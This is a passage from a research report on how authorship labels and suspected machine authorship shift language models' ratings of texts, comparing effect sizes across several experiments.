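The percentage points in the first and third rows measure different things. When two passages are similar in quality, a small change in impression can reverse a choice, so many choices may change even if scores would barely move. In the Queneau experiment, the neutral labels had an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations on the models. The largest effect in the story experiment, 0.57 points, was about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are closer than they look.

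Labels had less room to raise agreement, because average agreement without them was already above 90% for every combination of rater and author. A model can also agree with a statement whoever makes it, whereas originality and style are matters of taste, where a label may sway the rating. Logic is easier to check against a definition, which may be why labels hardly affected the models in Nahar's study. The people in that study may have found the fallacies harder to spot and relied more on the label.

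The age of the models does not explain the pattern, since Chae's were mostly newer than Nahar's and still responded to labels.

Suspicion may affect blind ratings by newer models. The raters in *The Unreliable Judges* could not identify machine-written answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon recognised nearly all the machine-written texts in the test by Desai and colleagues. If such a model also inferred the source while scoring, withholding the label would no longer keep it blind. A prejudice like the one in the Queneau experiment would then lower the scores of machine-written answers, while a preference for length would often raise them. Experiments in which models only identify the source, or only score the answers, cannot show whether models infer the source while scoring.
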